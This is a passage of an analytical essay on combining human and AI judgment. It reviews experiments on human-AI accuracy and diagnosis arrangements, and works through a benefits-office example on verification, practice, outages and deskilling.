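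The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They identified birds 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

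In more than 95% of these systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision, so the review covers little besides cooperating and verifying. Its baseline, the better of the human and AI scores, is also slightly too high, because when people and AI are about equally good, the better score is partly due to luck.

The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and few of them involved generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and pool newer experiments that did. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. Only 171 results allowed a comparison with whichever of the two did better alone, and in those the combinations did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding is exploratory because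 those experiments may have differed in other ways. The analysis can't show how any arrangement affects skill over time.

Some experiments do find that people improve a stronger AI's results. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly alone, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. They even improved on questions that the AI could not solve. A current model would leave them less to add. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the poor average result to too little attention to human learning. That is plausible, because a participant in a short experiment has little time to learn where the AI goes wrong. An officer has years, but she can learn this only if somebody tells her which of the drafts she approved were wrong.

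### Keeping the two judgments apart

A person can't follow wrong advice she never sees. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compares five arrangements for medical diagnosis. In one, called displacement, a doctor diagnoses the case alone. If the AI agrees with her, her diagnosis stands. If it disagrees, a second doctor diagnoses the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority view of the two doctors and the AI decides.

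The table gives the share of correct diagnoses in their four studies.

| Arrangement | Knee scans | Heart tracings | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor sees the AI's advice with the case | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Doctor judges first, then sees the advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |
| Doctor alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
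| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |

Displacement performed best in three studies, though its lead on the X-rays was not significant. It did badly on the heart tracings, where a second opinion was right only about half the time. Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement by drawing at random from diagnoses that doctors had recorded before seeing any advice, so no doctor actually worked this way. Real doctors might be less careful if they knew a colleague would settle the doubtful cases.

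In both studies that compared the two approaches, doctors who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice did worse than doctors who saw the advice immediately. Judging first gives people practice and may protect them from some wrong advice, but it can also make them stick to their own mistakes.

Displacement works because two people and an AI seldom make the same mistake. If doctors are right with probability H, the AI is right with probability A, and their errors are independent, the expected accuracy is

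HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second doctor sides with the correct one. For the knee scans, the formula gives 87% with H = 0.76 and A = 0.80, which matches the simulation. For the endoscopy videos, the formula predicted 89% and the simulation gave 85%, perhaps because some videos were hard for everyone.

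Other evidence supports combining separate judgments. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* (Max Planck Society) reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone because the two make different errors. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes a Swedish breast-screening trial in which one radiologist and an AI system read the images independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. Patients went for further tests if either reading suggested cancer. Screening became more sensitive and took less work.

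These arrangements should also preserve skill well, since the radiologist still reads every image unaided. Cabitza and colleagues rated the deskilling risk of each arrangement by their own judgment and did not measure any doctor's skill over time.

### Criteria besides accuracy

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who proposed the four stages and ten levels of automation, also suggested how to choose among them. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and first asks how it would affect the people involved, including their workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. She then considers how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and changes the level if either step reveals a problem. This is still a good order, because a designer who starts with reliability may never consider the effects on people.

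Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler (2025), in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, identified 24 factors in the empirical literature and found that they affect one another, often in non-linear ways, so no checklist will predict the result exactly. For the benefits office, six considerations probably matter most.

**Relative accuracy.** The office should compare officers and software on each kind of application, since the software may be more accurate overall but less accurate for applicants with irregular incomes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends also asking which party has relevant information that the other lacks. An officer who can phone the employer may be worth involving even if the software reads payslips more accurately than she does.

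**Severity and reversibility of errors.** If the office can cancel a wrong letter before it goes out, supervising may be enough. If a refusal could lead to a tenant losing his home, an officer should approve it first, provided she catches enough errors to justify the check.

A supervisor needs enough time to notice a fault and stop the system before it causes harm. When a system acts within seconds, a person can realistically only set its limits in advance.

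**Ease of checking.** If an officer would have to rework the whole file to check the AI's draft, she might as well make her own decision before seeing the draft.

**Likelihood and length of outages.** Average downtime is a poor guide to how much unaided skill an office needs, because the length of each outage also matters. In an example by Gan and Gan, the checker is unavailable 20% of the time. If the outages are short, the organisation has reason to start investing in skill once it bears 6.1% of the harm from missed errors. If they are long, the threshold falls to 3.4%.

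**Learners or experts.** A learner needs practice at steps that an expert could hand over to AI without immediate harm. In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici propose a model to predict whether a system will help novices or experts more. They divide work with AI into providing input, evaluating the output and editing the output. If the input is preset and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing, the system should have a levelling effect, letting novices perform almost like experts. If these steps need knowledge of the field, it should have a multiplier effect, widening the gap between novices and experts.

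Existing studies only partly fit this. A system that suggested replies to customer service agents raised the output of novices and low-skilled workers by 34% but hardly helped experienced ones. But in medical coding, experienced staff gained more because they could reject unsuitable codes faster. Crowston and Bolici also expected skill at writing prompts to matter, but they found no study in which it gave experienced workers an advantage, and they call their main prediction speculation.

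Levelling has also been described as deskilling, but in Bainbridge's sense that the job requires less skill. The danger for an employer is that, if new staff perform well with the system, the office may stop training them and find out only during an outage that they can't do the job alone.

#### A protocol for saying no

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), of the bank Santander's AI lab, turn several of these considerations into a formal procedure. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out gradual losses, such as the loss of unwritten knowledge. Their procedure has five gates, which a role must pass in order.

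| Gate | Condition for passing | Result if the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation brings a net benefit of at least 15% | Keep the human role |
| Unwritten knowledge | Risk score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Resilience | Risk score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Regulation | Risk score below 0.70 | AI acts, a person supervises |
| Trust | Risk score below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |

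A role that passes all five still gets a supervisor if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more. Otherwise the organisation automates it and reviews the decision every quarter. In the worked examples, the bank would automate invoice entry, keep people in charge of sorting incidents and reviewing system designs, and let AI assist managers who coach staff. If the bank had considered only savings, it would have automated all four.

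The procedure makes a manager write down reasons that she might otherwise ignore. However, staff at the lab agreed on the weights among themselves, and nobody has yet tested whether the scores predict good decisions. Some results also look lenient. For example, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback, little ability to detect new threats and three other systems depending on it scores 0.61 on resilience, which is enough to pass that gate.

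The four outcomes also don't include verifying. If the benefits office failed the regulation gate because tenants can lose their homes, the procedure would recommend a supervisor, but the same risk might be a reason to require approval before a letter goes out.

### Two years in the benefits office

The office can estimate the value of a role by counting errors. In an invented example, the software gets 40 of the month's 1,000 applications wrong, and officers working without it get 100 wrong. Officers who verify the software's drafts catch 60% of its errors but introduce errors into 1% of the correct drafts.

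The officers catch 24 of the software's 40 errors and miss 16. They also spoil 9.6 of its 960 correct drafts, so 25.6 decisions are wrong. That is fewer than the 40 the software would get wrong alone, even though the software is much better than the officers. But if their catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, they miss 32 errors and still spoil 9.6 drafts. The total rises to 41.6 wrong decisions, which is worse than having no check.

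The officers break even at a catch rate of 24%, where they correct as many drafts as they spoil. The assumed 60% may be too high, since even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did worse than that when the suggestion was wrong.

Better software raises the break-even rate. If the supplier halves the errors to 20 a month, officers who still spoil 1% of correct drafts have to catch 49% of the errors to break even. With 10 errors a month, they would have to catch 99%. An arrangement that suited the office when it bought the software can therefore become wrong after an update, even if the officers perform as well as before.

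Now suppose the software is unavailable for one month in 24, and the officers decide every application by hand. They make their usual 100 errors that month if they have kept in practice, and 200 if they haven't. To keep in practice, they decide 10% of the applications unaided in every ordinary month. An unaided decision takes 30 minutes and checking a draft takes 12, not counting the time spent redoing rejected drafts.

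| Arrangement | Errors in an ordinary month | Errors in the outage month | Errors in 24 months | Officers' hours in an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying, with 10% of cases decided unaided | 33.0 | 100 | 860 | 230 |
| Verifying without practice, catch rate falls to 20% | 41.6 | 200 | 1,157 | 200 |
| Verifying without practice, catch rate stays at 60% | 25.6 | 200 | 789 | 200 |
| Software alone | 40.0 | 200 | 1,120 | 0 |

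The office should make officers practise if their ability to catch errors decays without practice. If it doesn't decay, practice causes more errors than it prevents, because officers get 10 of every 100 unaided cases wrong and the outage is short. To choose, the office therefore has to measure the catch rate of officers who have stopped deciding cases themselves. With these numbers, practice reduces the total number of errors if that rate averages less than about 52% over the ordinary months. The table assumes that the rate drops to 20% immediately. If it instead fell gradually and averaged 40%, there would be about 973 errors without practice, still more than the 860 with it.

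A longer outage also favours practice. If the software were unavailable for two months, practice would lead to fewer errors even if the catch rate never fell (927 compared with 963).

The choice also depends on the officers' time. Practice takes 30 hours a month and prevents 297 errors over the two years compared with verifying without practice and losing the skill, which is a little over two hours per error. Verifying with practice takes about 20 hours for each error it prevents compared with using the software alone. Spending 20 hours may be well worth it to prevent a wrong refusal, but wasteful for a trivial mistake.

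The calculation assumes that officers can keep their catch rate at 60% by deciding 10% of cases themselves. Nobody has shown this for work like theirs, so an office that starts such a scheme should test its officers regularly and adjust the share based on the results.

#### Making practice cheaper

In this example, practice is unfair to the 100 applicants whose cases officers decide unaided, because they are about four times as likely as the others to get a wrong decision. The office can avoid most of this unfairness by comparing each unaided decision with the software's draft before sending the letter, and sending disagreements to a second officer, as in displacement.

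If the two officers and the software make independent errors, fewer than 2 of the 100 practice cases end up wrong instead of 10. The total for the two years falls to about 669, which is lower than without practice even if the catch rate never decays. The second opinions take only about seven hours a month. Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since both officers and the software may overlook the same employer's note. But the office needs to remove only about a third of the errors in the practice cases for this version to do better than no practice. Whether to practise then depends mainly on staff time.

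Handling all 1,000 applications this way would leave about 17 errors a month, the fewest of any arrangement here, and the officers would decide every case unaided. But it would take 566 hours a month, more than working without the software.

### Mixing roles

An office doesn't have to give everyone the same role all the time.

A configuration can mix roles by case. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 drafts, those for applicants with irregular incomes, contain 30 of the 40 errors. Officers who verify only these leave 12 errors, spoil 2.7 correct drafts and never see the other 10 errors. That makes 24.7 wrong drafts, slightly fewer than if they had verified everything, and it takes 60 hours instead of 200. The total is lower because verifying the other 700 drafts would have caught 6 errors but spoiled 6.9 correct drafts. At a catch rate of 60%, checking a group of drafts reduces errors only if more than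 about one in 61 is wrong. The manager has to know which groups exceed that rate, and she should still audit a sample of the rest in case their error rates change.

The office can also give different people different roles. At half an hour per file, a month-long outage requires 500 hours of unaided work, or about four full-time officers. The office could keep a group of that size in regular practice and let other staff concentrate on work such as helping applicants. The group would need some spare members to cover illness and resignations, and a way to train new ones. New officers should spend much of their first year deciding cases themselves, because they haven't developed the skill yet. But giving all the unaided work to beginners and only drafts to experts would be a mistake.

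The third possibility is to alternate over time between working with and without AI. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies differ on whether this preserves skill. The schedule probably matters less than whether the unaided files are hard enough and whether officers are told if they were right.

Buijsman and colleagues prefer giving people their own tasks to having them correct the AI. A driver-support system, for example, can stiffen the accelerator pedal and nudge the steering wheel while the person keeps driving. In the research they cite, drivers with this support react as fast as those without it, whereas drivers who only watch an automated car react more slowly the more they trust it. Where separate tasks are impractical, they recommend regular unaided work, though they know of no results on whether training designed for AI helps.

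### Signs that a role has drifted

A role can change without anyone deciding to change it. If the office records what officers ask the software, it can see whether a growing share of requests are for a complete answer, which is an early sign that officers have moved from cooperating with the software to verifying its answers.

A drop in the share of planted errors that officers catch is a stronger sign of drift. Better software can cause drift. Crowston and Bolici describe an experiment in which expert recruiters with a less accurate AI read applications more carefully and made better choices than those with a more accurate one. The office should therefore test its officers as well as the software after every major update.

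Outside pressure can also cause drift. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of NarxCare, an American system that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. They officially make the decision, but many will hesitate to reject the system's advice.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues propose a warning that covers a whole process instead of one role. It signals "automation debt" when automated steps make up at least 80% of the process's total working time. This can reveal a problem that grew out of separate, reasonable decisions. But the warning switches off if a regulator requires a person at any step. In their example of a loan process, automated steps make up exactly 80% of the time, and a legally required supervisor cancels the warning. The legal requirement doesn't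 guarantee that the supervisor can still judge a loan, so an office should keep the warning on until it has tested her.

### When an organisation can let a skill lapse

People don't need to maintain every skill forever. Few people mind, for example, that calculators have made them worse at mental arithmetic. But Buijsman and colleagues explain that calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot, whereas current AI systems often give no sign that they have gone wrong. They add that children still learn arithmetic before they rely on calculators, because learning it gives them a general sense of numbers.

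A skill can therefore lapse more safely if the tool rarely fails, its failures are obvious, and no other skill depends on the lapsed one. In the benefits office, copying figures from payslips by hand might meet the first two conditions, but it doesn't meet the third if copying is the only reason an officer looks at every month's figures. Recognising an unexplained payment meets none of the three.

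People may not need to practise every kind of judgment either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* distinguishes deciding what to aim for from evaluating an output, and argues that only the skill of evaluating clearly erodes when people hand over work. On this view, the manager could forget how to read a payslip and still know that a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong award.

I'd be too optimistic to rely on that distinction, given the experiments that Buijsman and colleagues cite.

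In one study, people wrote about social media with an assistant that was biased for or against it. Both their texts and their opinions afterwards leaned towards the assistant's view. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. An officer who reads AI-drafted refusals for years might likewise come to see irregular incomes as suspicious without deciding to.

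Resilience is a reason to preserve skills, because a tool may become unavailable even if it never breaks down. Crowston and Bolici describe a company whose accounting software had automated one process so thoroughly that its accountants could no longer perform it. Nobody noticed until switching to a less automated package disrupted the company's work. A supplier can also raise its prices or withdraw a product, and a customer that can't work without the product has little bargaining power.

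The loss of a skill can be hard to reverse. An office that has stopped practising can start again while somebody still remembers how to decide an application and can teach the others. Once the last person who remembers has left, the office has to rebuild the skill from manuals and old files. This is a reason to make sure a few staff keep the skill, even if most lose it.

The argument from autonomy concerns the officer herself. Buijsman and colleagues hold that a person governs her own decisions in a field only if she is competent to make them and acts on values that are really hers. By this standard, an officer can lose autonomy even if the office never has an outage and the applicants get better decisions. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes practitioners who have to supervise work they could not do themselves and who remain responsible for the outcome.

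Autonomy alone, however, is a weak reason to make an officer practise a skill she doesn't want to keep. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may reasonably give up some ability to write code if she can achieve more with an AI assistant. An officer might also be glad to stop reading payslips and spend her time with applicants. Autonomy is a much stronger reason not to make her sign refusals that she can no longer judge. If the office lets her skill lapse, it should take her name off the refusal letters and hold the manager who chose the arrangement responsible for them.
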